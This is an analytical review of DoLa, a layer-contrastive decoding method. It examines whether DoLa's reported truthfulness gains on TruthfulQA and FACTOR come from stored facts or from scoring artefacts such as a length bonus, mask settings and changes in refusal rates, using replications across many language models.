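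*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, written by the benchmark's creators, warns of a possible flaw in the older multiple-choice versions that could inflate scores. It reports that models performed very similarly on a corrected version and concludes that past results are probably valid. This is reassuring about models exploiting the flaw, but a length bonus comes from the scoring, regardless of what the model does.

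Chuang and colleagues defend their choice by saying that DoLa does much better than the baseline under both ways of scoring. This is true for LLaMA-7B, and Da Silva and colleagues call the gain that remains with the softmax "substantial". But the DoLa paper gives softmax scores only for the 7B model. Its large MC2 and MC3 gains at 13B, 33B and 65B were all measured with the scoring that favours length, and those models gained almost nothing on MC1.

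### Contrasting with the word-embedding layer

The embedding-layer control should help identify the source of the gain, because the reading at layer 0 depends only on the latest token and can't reflect the question. Contrasting with this layer still produced about nine-tenths of DoLa's MC2 gain at every model size. The control's MC2 score was 61.7 at 7B, compared with 63.8 for DoLa, and 63.6 at 65B, compared with 64.6.

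Scoring is probably the main reason. Chuang and colleagues compare the control with DoLa's scores from the runs without softmax, so the same length bonus seems to affect both. If layer 0 gave each of LLaMA's 32,000 tokens the same probability, 1/32,000, contrast would add log 32,000, or about 10.4, to every token's log-probability. A softmax would cancel this constant and make contrast identical to ordinary decoding, but without one the constant stays in the score.

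The actual layer-0 reading is probably not flat, so the control, which subtracts this reading, may also remove a general baseline. Some words are likely after a given token whatever the question, and subtracting layer 0 removes part of that advantage. This could make answers more truthful on a test full of familiar misconceptions. Such a gain would not need an explanation specific to layers, because one can remove the baseline without looking inside the model. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* evaluates one method on TruthfulQA that does this by subtracting the probability an answer has without its context.

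Stored facts could also contribute to the gain, because subtracting layer 0 leaves them in the score. But ordinary decoding already uses those facts. The stored-fact explanation is right only if contrast gives them more weight, and a gain with layer 0 is no evidence that it does. Running the control with the softmax would show how much of the effect comes from the scoring, but the DoLa paper doesn't report that test.

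DoLa's advantage over the control is a better measure of any contribution from late layers. This advantage is 1.0 to 2.6 points on MC2 and 2.0 to 4.6 on MC3, but it may be slightly inflated because Chuang and colleagues used MC3 to select DoLa's group of candidate layers. When they let DoLa choose from all the even-numbered layers instead, it did no better than the control on MC2 at 13B and worse at 65B.

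The fixed-layer results are harder to dismiss. Contrasting LLaMA-7B's final layer with layer 30 gave an MC3 of 40.0, about ten points more than Da Silva and colleagues got from their best constant. LLaMA-13B did nearly as well with layer 38, also two layers from the end. MC3 depends only on rank, so scale can't explain these gains, and a uniform bonus for length doesn't seem to be enough. The true answers apparently do gain on the false ones in the last two layers. This could be because of their content, as the stored-fact explanation requires, or because of a feature of their wording that happens to rise late. The advantage was gone by LLaMA-33B, where the fixed layers lowered MC1 by almost four points.

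### The mask

The DoLa paper states that this test used the usual mask of 0.1 and, as on FACTOR, set masked tokens to −1000. When Da Silva and colleagues used that setting with the softmax, LLaMA-7B got 208 questions right on MC1, two fewer than with ordinary decoding. It reached 260, close to the originally reported 31.9%, only when they set the mask to zero, which admits every token.

Chuang and colleagues most likely ran the multiple-choice test with the mask off. With the mask at zero, the replication comes within 0.2 points of their softmax results on all three measures, while at 0.1 it falls short by 6 to 9 points. In *SH2*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran DoLa on LLaMA-7B following the official instructions and got 31.95, 52.21 and 28.17, nearly identical to the original softmax results. Those instructions, in Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"*, give commands for this test that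 set the layers but not the mask, so the script uses its default mask value. A default of zero would explain all of these numbers.

The error could instead be in the replication. Da Silva and colleagues' printed formula compares the early layer's probability with the threshold, whereas DoLa uses the final layer's. If their code followed the printed formula, a mask of 0.1 would exclude far more tokens than it should. The formula is probably only a misprint, because with the same mask they scored 62.5% on FACTOR's news articles, close to the original 62.0%. An error in their mask would also not explain why the original results match runs without a mask.

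Turning the mask off is defensible in a multiple-choice test, where the model only scores answers that are already written and so can't produce nonsense. The mask also creates its own length bias, in the opposite direction, because a long answer has more chances to contain a masked token. But without the mask, the score includes ratios between very small probabilities, which Chuang and colleagues call unstable. The test also no longer evaluates the rule that DoLa uses to write text.

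The mask has the opposite effect on FACTOR. With the mask at zero, LLaMA-7B scored 58.8% on the news articles, compared with 58.5% for ordinary decoding, so nearly all of its 4-point gain there depends on the mask. None of the six mask settings that Da Silva and colleagues tried improved both FACTOR and TruthfulQA's MC1 by more than a point. If contrast brought out stored facts, we would expect one setting to help on both tests. This is only moderate evidence against the stored-fact explanation, because a penalty of 1,000 points is a crude way to score fixed text and could hide a real effect.

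MC2 is a poor guide to which setting is better. When Da Silva and colleagues tightened the mask to 0.9, MC2 rose to 55.6, above its value with no mask, while MC1 fell to 24.7, below ordinary decoding. At the published setting of 0.1, DoLa improves on ordinary decoding for LLaMA-7B by 3.6 points on MC2 and 0.1 on MC3, but does slightly worse on MC1. The gain with the softmax on and the mask off still needs an explanation. For the smallest LLaMA model, it is 50 questions on MC1, 11.5 points on MC2 and 8.8 points on MC3.

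## Cases where contrast produced more false statements

In the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, models write their own answers, so the length bonus from the multiple-choice scoring does not apply. Chuang and colleagues put six example questions and answers in the prompt, always took the highest-scoring token, and contrasted with the same upper layers as before. A version of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, trained for the task graded each answer for truth and informativeness.

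The grading counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, so a model could score 100% for truth by refusing every question. Chuang and colleagues therefore emphasise a joint score, the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. The 12 to 17 point improvement in their abstract refers to this score. The table gives each percentage with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa. MPT-7B is a model from MosaicML. False answers are those that the grader did not accept as truthful.

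| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Refusals | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 69.6 → 57.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 61.2 → 51.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 37.5 → 43.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 49.8 → 45.7 |
| MPT-7B | 37.3 → 53.4 | 26.6 → 46.0 | not given | 62.7 → 46.6 |

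### False answers and refusals

The 33B model gained the most of the LLaMA models on the joint score, but it is also the only model in the table that gave more false answers with DoLa. Its share of false answers rose by 6.1 points, or about 50 of the 817 questions. Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa consistently improves truthfulness, which is wrong for this model. The joint score does not show the increase in false answers because it counts both refusals and false answers as failures, so it rises when a true answer replaces a refusal but does not fall when a false answer does.

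At the smaller sizes, refusals can explain very little of the drop in false answers. LLaMA-7B rarely refused, and its false answers fell by 11.7 points. Even if all of its remaining refusals had replaced false answers, at least 11.1 points, or about 90 questions, must have gone from false to true. The same reasoning gives at least 7.9 points for LLaMA-13B. For MPT-7B, false answers fell by 16.1 points, and truthful but uninformative answers made up 7.4% of the total with DoLa, so at least 8.7 points must have become both true and informative. These are real corrections by the grader's standard, and they are better evidence for DoLa than any of the multiple-choice gains.

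The LLaMA-33B results are harder to interpret. After subtracting refusals, truthful answers rose from 24.4% to 48.2% of all questions. Refusals fell by 29.9 points, so previously refused questions could in principle account for the whole 23.8-point increase, and DoLa might not have corrected a single false answer. But it would then have had to answer about 80% of those questions correctly, when ordinary decoding was right on only 39% of the questions it answered.

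It is more plausible that DoLa was right on about 52% of the previously refused questions, the same rate as on all the questions it answered. Those questions would then account for 15.7 points of new true answers and 14.2 points of new false ones. The other 8.1 points of the increase in true answers would be false answers that DoLa corrected, minus any true answers it made false. The same calculation gives 13 points of net corrections at 7B, 12 at 13B and 11 at 65B. DoLa therefore probably corrected false answers at every size, but at 33B the false answers that replaced refusals outnumbered the corrections.

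These estimates assume that the grader marked every refusal as truthful. The grader was not entirely reliable, since it marked only 31.0% of LLaMA-33B's ordinary answers as uninformative when 38.1% were refusals. Da Silva and colleagues did not repeat the open-ended test, because OpenAI no longer offers the GPT-3 models needed to grade it.

The stored-fact explanation accounts for a fall in refusals only where the model knew the answer. Results from the older method of contrasting two models suggest a simpler cause. With LLaMA-33B, that method raised refusals from 38.1% to 62.7% and cut false answers to 18.5%. Chuang and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt mentions "I have no comment" and LLaMA-33B follows instructions better than the 7B model they subtracted. If they are right, contrast amplified a difference in how well the two models follow instructions, which is unrelated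 to facts.

The same reasoning can explain why DoLa had the opposite effect. In the Nobel Prize example, LLaMA-7B had settled by its middle layers on the words it copied from the question. If it also settles early on a refusal phrase from the prompt, that phrase gains little probability in the upper layers, and DoLa will favour an answer whose probability is still rising, whether or not the answer is true. This is a conjecture, because Chuang and colleagues did not measure at which layers the probability of a refusal rises.

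Another possible cause is the repetition penalty they used with DoLa, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. If it also applied to the prompt, as it does in common implementations, it would have made the refusal phrase less likely with or without the layer contrast. They tested the penalty's effect only on reasoning problems. If they also used it when contrasting two models, it is unlikely to be the main cause, because refusals rose with that method.

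*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied the loss of refusals directly, in models that answer questions about images. The contrast method it examined takes the model's prediction for the original image and subtracts its prediction for a noisy copy. Across nine models and 21,816 answers about photographs of food, this method produced only three abstentions. Telling the models to abstain when unsure did not solve the problem. They usually responded more strongly to that instruction when the image was noisy, so subtracting the noisy-image prediction made abstention less likely and turned justified abstentions into wrong answers. Layer contrast does the same subtraction, but with an early layer's prediction instead of the noisy-image prediction.

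### Sample answers from LLaMA-33B

Chuang and colleagues print several of LLaMA-33B's answers to TruthfulQA. In five cases DoLa turned a false answer into a true one, and in one it turned a refusal into a false answer. They chose the examples, so these counts don't show how often each change happens, but the wording of the answers gives some indication of what contrast did.

Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the model answered July 4, 1776 with ordinary decoding and August 2, 1776 with DoLa. The second date is correct, and the model had almost certainly stored it, because avoiding July 4 would still have left every other day of the year to choose from. Asked for the spiciest part of a chili pepper, the model answered "the seeds" with ordinary decoding and the placenta and pith with DoLa, which is also too specific to be a lucky guess.

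The question about missing persons is less clear. With ordinary decoding, the model repeated the common belief that one should wait 24 hours before filing a report. With DoLa, it correctly answered that people can report someone missing immediately, and added a vague reason about police procedures. But few answers remain once the model stops giving a number of hours. The same is true of a question about how to contact the dead, where DoLa replaced séances and Ouija boards with a statement that no scientific way is known. In both cases the model may have stored the fact, or contrast may only have steered it away from a stock phrase, leaving the true answer as the obvious alternative.

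The refusal came in response to a question about the effects of red shoes. Ordinary decoding gave "I have no comment", while DoLa produced the claim that red shoes make it harder to hide because people notice them easily. The grader marked this false, and Chuang and colleagues accept that it is incorrect, though the grade is arguable because bright shoes are easy to notice. Either way, DoLa replaced the refusal with an answer that looks made up to suit the question rather than recalled as a fact.

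Longer answers leave more room for false statements. Chuang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare LLaMA's answers to 80 general questions, with and without DoLa. One question asked how many atoms are in a grain of salt, which is roughly 10¹⁸. Ordinary decoding gave a short, incorrect calculation that ended at 10¹¹. DoLa gave a more detailed one that ended at 7 × 10²⁵, which is even further off. It also stated that each molecule of NaCl has two sodium atoms, and it gave two different totals in its last sentence. GPT-4 gave DoLa's answer an 8, praising its accuracy and detail, and gave the other answer a 4.

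### Contrast in small models

Before DoLa, *The Benefits of Bad Advice* (Gera, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) contrasted the layers of much smaller models. Its method, autocontrastive decoding, was intended to improve the quality of generated text, not its accuracy. The main model was GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters.

The researchers trained a separate output matrix for every second layer instead of applying the model's own output matrix to an early layer. They kept the rest of the model frozen and trained each matrix to predict the next token from that layer's state. These matrices should avoid much of the error in the logit lens. They then contrasted layer 24 with layer 12, using the same score and mask threshold (a tenth) as DoLa. Tokens outside the mask kept their ordinary probabilities instead of dropping to zero.

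GPT-2 Medium tends to get stuck in loops. On passages from Wikipedia, contrast raised a measure of varied wording from 0.21 to 0.75 and kept the text slightly closer to its topic. Human judges rated the results slightly above those of GPT-2 XL, a model four times the size. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a word from the wider context of a passage, accuracy rose from 43% to 55%. But contrast did not improve the prediction of ordinary text overall. Gera and colleagues suggest that it strengthens abilities that belong to the higher layers while introducing other biases.

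In its limitations section, *The Benefits of Bad Advice* warns that the method can also increase hallucination. The evidence is only "anecdotal", with no counts, but developers have little reason to invent a fault in their own method. The paper's examples of successful output also show the problem. One prompt began a sentence about the first ironclads with all-steel armour, naming the *Caio Duilio*, a nineteenth-century Italian warship. Ordinary decoding invented a second name and then repeated the prompt. With contrast, the model dated the ship to 1230, added a "Saxon Magnus" from 1252, and gave both steel shields. Another continuation escaped a loop by quoting a professor who was probably invented.

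These examples suggest that better text can contain more false statements because it repeats itself less and so makes more new claims. If the model has stored few relevant facts, many of those claims will be wrong. This effect has no direct connection with the layer at which facts appear.

Chuang and colleagues responded to the warning by running DoLa on GPT-2 Medium. It did not help on any of the tests they used.

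| Test | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 23.5 | 22.9 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 20.0 | 16.4 |
| FACTOR, News | 41.0 | 22.2 |
| FACTOR, Wiki | 31.6 | 20.9 |

Scores on both parts of FACTOR fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models lack the capacity to learn many facts, so their layers differ too little for contrast to help. They conclude that DoLa works only in large models, which store different knowledge in different layers.

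A lack of facts would explain why contrast brings no gain, but not why it lowers scores. The second half of the conjecture explains part of these losses. If two layers make nearly the same prediction, contrast erases the preferences they share, and FACTOR scores would fall towards the 25% expected from guessing. They should not fall much further unless the method systematically prefers false continuations. Someone guessing on a test of 1,000 items would score below 22.3% only about one time in forty, so the Wiki result in particular is unlikely to be due to chance.

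The results with trained exits also count against the conjecture. Layers 12 and 24 of this model were distinct enough for contrast to raise LAMBADA accuracy by 12 points, though they might still hold no distinct facts, since LAMBADA tests the use of context. The real problem may be that DoLa applies the model's output matrix directly to early layers instead of using trained exits. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 for MPT-7B because that model uses the same weights for its word vectors and its output matrix, so reading layer 0 mostly returns the token the model has just read. GPT-2 shares its weights in the same way, but their account of the GPT-2 test does not mention excluding layer 0. If they left it in, DoLa would often have chosen it as the layer whose prediction differed most from the final layer's, and divided by that meaningless prediction.

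The mask may also have hurt performance. Gera and colleagues had warned that setting masked tokens to minus infinity discards useful information when a test compares a fixed set of options, as FACTOR does. DoLa's penalty of −1000 on FACTOR is almost as severe, and it can fall on the words of a true sentence, because a weak model often gives them low probability. Running FACTOR with trained exits and the gentler mask would help decide between these explanations. For now, the GPT-2 result shows that contrast can make a model worse at telling true text from false, but it provides little evidence about how facts are stored.

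### Counts of removed errors and spoiled answers

A change in an overall score does not show how many right answers a method spoiled, because corrected answers offset them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted spoiled and corrected answers separately for four models trained to follow instructions. For each model, they selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers to factual questions, all given with an average confidence of at least 95%. There were about 600 of each for three models and about 410 of each for Tulu-3-8B. They then applied DoLa, contrasting the final layer with the one two layers before it.

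The table compares DoLa with a control run of ordinary decoding, which also changed a few answers. Net is the number of errors removed minus the number of right answers made wrong.

| Model | Errors removed, DoLa (control) | Right answers spoiled, DoLa (control) | Net, DoLa (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37 (22) | 3 (1) | +34 (+21) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 (3) | 117 (0) | −83 (+3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 (19) | 6 (2) | +14 (+17) |
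| Tulu-3-8B | 9 (2) | 7 (5) | +2 (−3) |

Across the four models, DoLa removed 100 confident errors but lost 133 right answers. Most of the losses were in Qwen3-8B, which lost nearly a fifth of its right answers. The other three models lost few, but DoLa helped them little more than the control did. Its best result was a net gain of 13 over the control for Mistral-7B. These figures may overstate DoLa's benefit, because an error counts as removed even if the model abstains or hedges instead of giving the right answer.

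Choosing very confident answers puts DoLa at a disadvantage, because its usual mask blocks corrections to tokens with a probability above 91%, and most tokens in these answers are probably above that limit. The mask should also have protected the right answers. Confidence here is averaged over an answer's tokens, so some tokens may have fallen below the limit, but that seems unlikely to account for 117 spoiled answers. Huang and colleagues also define layer contrast by a formula without a mask. They probably tested it that way, in which case the published version of DoLa would have done less harm to Qwen3-8B.

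A separate test by Huang and colleagues supports this reading. They tried 24 variants of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers from each of two models, subtracting only a fraction of the early layer's scores. Results varied widely with the layer and the method of subtraction. In Mistral-7B, contrast with layer 20 corrected 22 errors and lost 16 right answers, while contrast with layer 30 corrected 7 and lost 23. In Qwen3-8B, one variant that used the second-to-last layer lost 198 of the 200 right answers. Contrast should have favoured that model's right answers, because they usually reached first place only around the last layer. Most likely, nonsensical tokens with tiny early probabilities rose even more steeply, which is the failure the mask is meant to prevent.

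The same test measured where the right answer ranked among all tokens when the model was confidently wrong. Contrast did not improve this rank in any of the eight variants that Huang and colleagues report. For Mistral-7B, the rank stayed at 16 in one variant and worsened to between 20 and 23 in the others. For Qwen3-8B, it worsened from 7 to between 7.5 and 4,533. If contrast generally brought out stored facts, the right answer should have moved up at least some of the time. But many questions were about obscure people and places, and the models may never have learned the answers.

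## Ten models, and the layer at which right and wrong answers rise

Most of the results in DoLa's favour come from the original LLaMA models of 2023. Da Silva and colleagues, who found the length bias in the TruthfulQA scoring, ran DoLa on LLaMA-7B and nine other models. The ten belong to the Llama, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families and have 7 to 72 billion parameters.

For each model, they tried four ranges of candidate layers with the usual mask of 0.1 and kept the range with the best MC1 score. They then tried six mask values with that range, applying the softmax throughout. They chose the settings on the same questions they report results for, so any resulting bias should favour DoLa. The search could still have missed better settings, because a range that does badly at 0.1 might do well with the mask off.

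All figures in the table are percentages. The FACTOR scores are for its news articles only.

| Model | MC1, ordinary | MC1, DoLa at its best | MC1, DoLa with mask of 0.1 | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa at its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 | 32 | 25 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 23 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 26 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 29 | 76 | 76 |
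| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 30 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 24 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 28 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 38 | 82 | 82 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia gained on MC1, by about 50 and 29 questions out of 817. Qwen 2 72B lost about 41. With the mask at 0.1, the setting DoLa uses to write text, nine of the ten models did worse than with ordinary decoding. On FACTOR, only Llama 1 gained more than about a point.

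Under DoLa, Pythia did best on TruthfulQA with the mask off, but on FACTOR, turning off the usual mask of 0.1 cut its score from 46% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

An appendix gives different baselines for three models. With these, Llama 3 70B's tie would become a loss of 1.5 points, and Qwen 2 7B's loss would become a gain of 1.8 points. The Qwen baseline is probably a copying error, because the model's baselines on all three TruthfulQA measures match, to four decimal places, its DoLa scores with the lower half of the layers. Llama 2 70B loses with either baseline.

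The ties are closer than the rounded figures suggest. With the mask off, Mistral scored 31.6 on MC1 with and without DoLa, and its MC2 and MC3 scores changed by less than 0.1 points. OLMo and Llama 3 8B changed almost as little. DoLa apparently barely changed these models' probabilities, as would happen if the early layer gave every token about the same probability. The ties are therefore evidence that DoLa did nothing useful in these models, but they are little evidence on whether tokens that rise late tend to be true.

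### The shared rise

To explain the missing gains, Da Silva and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer on TruthfulQA. They plotted the average probability of the right answer, the wrong answer, and whichever token ranked first. The right and wrong answers both stayed near zero through the early layers, then rose sharply at the same layer. They conclude that an early layer's probabilities cannot distinguish the two, and that DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers is flawed.

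The gap formula makes this argument precise. If the early layer gives the right answer A and the wrong answer B equal probabilities, then g_M = 0 and

S(A) − S(B) = g_N − 0 = g_N

If the gap between the two answers' scores is zero at the early layer, contrast ranks them exactly as ordinary decoding does. This fits the ties in Mistral, OLMo and Llama 3 8B, but it can't explain Llama 1's gain or Qwen 2 72B's loss, which both require the ranking to change. Yet Da Silva and colleagues describe right and wrong answers rising together in all ten models, including Llama 1.

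Their own FACTOR results also indicate that some layers favour certain answers before the final layer. Contrasting with layers from the upper half lowered Qwen 2 7B's score from 69% to 50%, while contrasting with the lower half lowered it by only about a point. If the upper layers had given the continuations equal probabilities, subtracting them would not have lowered the score so much.

Da Silva and colleagues examined whether the way developers train models could explain the late rise. Many recent models go through a second stage of pretraining, with better text and smaller updates. OLMo's developers have published copies of the model from different points in training, so the researchers could compare the two stages. They found no significant difference. The shared rise was already present after 100 billion tokens, about 4% of OLMo's training.

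This result also weakens an explanation based on the amount of training text. The two models that gained on MC1 were trained on the least text, 300 billion tokens for Pythia and about a trillion for Llama 1, while the others with published figures were trained on at least two trillion. But OLMo showed the shared rise after training on only a third of Pythia's total. Da Silva and colleagues also compared design features such as the number of layers and vocabulary size, and found no pattern.

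They did find that the rise seems to begin where the running state stops changing much. For a running state r and the update h that a block adds to it, they defined a measure called apathy:

apathy = (1 + cosine of the angle between r and h) × (length of r − length of h)

Apathy is high when the state is much longer than the update and the two point in similar directions. In the plots, apathy starts to increase at about the layer where the predicted token rises, and this layer varies between models. This match was judged by eye, so it is only weak evidence that a single range of layers will not suit every model.

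Unlike the ten models, Google's Gemma 2 9B already gave its top-ranked token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Da Silva and colleagues point out that Google trained it to imitate a larger model. A simpler possible explanation is that Gemma models, like GPT-2, use the same weights for their word vectors and their output matrix. The high probability may therefore be for the token the model has just read, rather than for an answer reached early.

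### What the averaged curves can hide

On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, probabilities of one in a million and one in ten thousand both look like zero. Layer contrast uses their natural logarithms, which differ by 4.6. In the following invented example, the final layer gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.5, and there are two possible early readings.

| Early probability of the right answer | Early probability of the wrong answer | Score of the right answer | Score of the wrong answer |
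|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 8.0 | 13.1 |

Contrasting layers corrects the error in the first row and reinforces it in the second. In a plot of probabilities, the two answers in each row would stay at zero and then rise together.

Averaging can also hide differences between questions. If the early layer favours the right answer by 2 on half the questions and the wrong answer by 2 on the other half, the average gap is zero, although contrast could change many answers in both directions. TruthfulQA's answers are often whole sentences, and a true and a false answer may start with the same words. Those shared tokens would have to rise at the same layers in both answers, regardless of which facts the model has stored.

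Plotting the gap g layer by layer for each question, starting at the first token where the answers differ, would avoid these problems. Researchers could then count the errors that contrast would correct because the right answer gained on the wrong one in the late layers, and the right answers that it would spoil because they fell back. If contrast recovers stored facts, it should correct many more answers than it spoils on questions whose facts the model has stored. Repeating the plot with a tuned lens would show how much of the change in g comes from poor decoding.

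The shared rise is therefore weaker evidence against the stored-fact explanation than Da Silva and colleagues suggest. Their scores are stronger evidence because they show directly that DoLa did not improve most of these models' accuracy, whatever the reason.

### How models choose an answer letter

Da Silva and colleagues modelled their plots on *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. One test in that study needs no stored knowledge, because the prompt contains the answer. The prompt includes the statement that corn is yellow, followed by a question about corn's colour and four colours labelled A to D.

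To find the layer that determines the letter, they ran the same question twice with the right answer in different positions, so that the model answered A in one run and B in the other. They then copied the state at the last token position from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In OLMo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state after layer 24 switched the answer. But the letter's probability under the logit lens rose most at layers 26 and 29. A token's logit-lens probability can therefore rise several layers after the answer is determined, so a late rise doesn't prove that the model retrieved the answer late.

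Wiegreffe and colleagues also found how the answer letters' logits can rise together while the gap between them grows. In OLMo's late layers, the feed-forward blocks raised all four logits by similar amounts, and attention created the difference between them, as plots of that difference showed. However, the researchers averaged only over questions that the model got right, so the gap had to end in the right answer's favour.

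One of their variations comes close to the situation Chuang and colleagues designed DoLa for. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, OLMo first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. Subtracting a layer just before the switch would suppress the familiar but wrong letters. Late layers do correct an earlier tendency here, but the correction concerns the format of the answer rather than a fact about the world.

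More recent models show a similar jump. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four models on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. They ranked the four answer letters at every layer and looked for the layer where the model's eventual answer rose most steeply. The table shows the percentage of right answers read from each model's layers on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Guessing would score 25%.

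| Model | Decision layer | Before it | At it | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26 | 87 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24 | 63 | 80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30 | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45 | 68 | 76 |

Ranking the letters shows differences between probabilities too small to tell apart on a plot. In three of the models, the ranking in early layers had little or no relation to the right answer. Mistral's early layers did better than chance on this set and one other, so the jump is not equally sharp in every case.

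The early layers may give the letters unequal scores even when accuracy is near 25%. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report that the letters' ranking often fluctuated before the decision layer. Subtracting such a layer would change each letter's score by a more or less arbitrary amount, which could overturn right answers as well as wrong ones. This would explain losses like those of the Qwen 2 models better than an early gap of zero does.

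Contrast could still help when the early layer answers no better than chance. Suppose an early layer always favours the letter A, and the final layer still has some of that preference. The early layer will be right on only a quarter of the questions, but subtracting it removes a source of error. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw an early preference for A in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which they suggest may reflect how common the token is. DoLa needs an early layer that shares the final layer's mistakes, but that layer need not contain any information about the right answer.

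Both studies probably show more about how models choose answer letters than about how they recall facts. OLMo used largely the same layers for the colour questions as for much harder tests, and the decision layer was nearly the same across subjects. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal themselves think this layer is unlikely to store memories.

Huang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because their models answered factual questions in words. For each confident answer, they recorded the layer from which its first token stayed in first place. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the average was 28.4 for wrong answers and 27.3 for right ones. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36, the averages were 35.3 and 35.4. Confident wrong answers therefore settled about as late as right ones, which makes a late rise a poor sign of truth, as expected under the late-shift explanation. The right and wrong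 answers came from different questions, however, so the averages do not show how a right and a wrong answer to the same question would compare.

### Gains reported for newer models

The most favourable recent results come from Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. They compared DoLa with three methods that use attention to choose the early layer, for example by picking the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's. DoLa raised MC1 in all ten of their models, including some from families in which Da Silva and colleagues found no gain. Mistral-7B's score rose from 30.8 to 35.1, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 31.6 to 35.6.

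The most likely reason for the disagreement is the missing softmax. Sakai and colleagues state that they followed DoLa's evaluation protocol, which leaves out the softmax on this test and so lets answer length affect the score. Their Mistral results support this explanation. DoLa used layers from the lower half of the model and one of the attention methods used layers from the upper half, yet all four methods scored 35.0 or 35.1 on MC1 and within 0.2 points of one another on MC2 and MC3. As with layers 0 and 30 in LLaMA-7B, getting similar results from such different layers suggests that the gain does not come from facts entering at particular layers. A nearly flat early reading would give the same bonus per token at any layer. When Da Silva and colleagues added a constant to Mistral's ordinary logits, without contrasting layers, MC1 rose to 36.2.

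The FACTOR results are harder to explain away, because the original DoLa experiments kept the softmax on that benchmark. In both studies, Mistral gains almost nothing on news articles. But Sakai and colleagues also tested the Wikipedia part, which Da Silva and colleagues did not use, and found gains of 4.0 points for Mistral-7B, 3.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. These gains are the best evidence that DoLa can help newer models. However, Mistral's four scores lie between 64.4 and 64.6, so the choice of early layer hardly matters. The heavy penalty for masked tokens could produce such a gain on its own. Scoring the same continuations with the mask but no early layer would show whether it does.

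The gains also do not extend to every model. DoLa raised Gemma-2-2B's MC1 score by 7 points but lowered its FACTOR score from 52.4% to 40.4% on Wikipedia and from 67.7% to 46.5% on news. As with Pythia, the method seemed to make the model more truthful on one test but much worse at recognising true text on the other. The MC2 score of 3.0% that Sakai and colleagues list for this model is probably a calculation error, since it is hard to reconcile with the gains on MC1 and MC3.

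Sakai and colleagues examined LLaMA-33B more closely and concluded that DoLa concentrates confidence on one answer. The average gap between the best true answer and the best false one was 14.8 with DoLa, compared with 8.5 to 10.3 with the attention methods. The scores of the true answers were also more spread out, with a standard deviation of 31.3 compared with 17.5 to 23.6. They argue that this helps on MC1, where only the top answer counts, but hurts on MC2 and MC3.

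A difference in scale would explain most of this. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives 0.47 for DoLa and between 0.44 and 0.49 for the other methods, so by this measure DoLa separates true from false answers about as well as they do.

Question by question, DoLa and the attention method that differed from it most were both right on 150 questions. DoLa alone was right on 111 others, and the attention method alone on 87. Changing how the early layer is chosen therefore changed whether the answer was right on almost a quarter of the test, but changed the total by only 24 questions. If contrast mainly brought out facts that LLaMA-33B had stored, we would expect the two methods to agree more often. The disagreements look more like many close decisions that went one way or the other depending on what the method subtracted.

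Other tests on newer models offer DoLa little support. Huang and colleagues tried a weakened form of layer contrast on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, subtracting only a fifth of the early layer's logits. Confident errors fell from 324 to 297, and the model kept 97.1% of its confident right answers. If it had more than about 930 of those to begin with, it lost more confident right answers than confident errors. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) tested DoLa on QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and found no increase in the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. DoLa assumes that knowledge grows steadily from layer to layer, and the paper suggests that this model's uncertainty fluctuates too much between layers for that to hold. Because the test measured reasoning, it bears only indirectly on stored facts.

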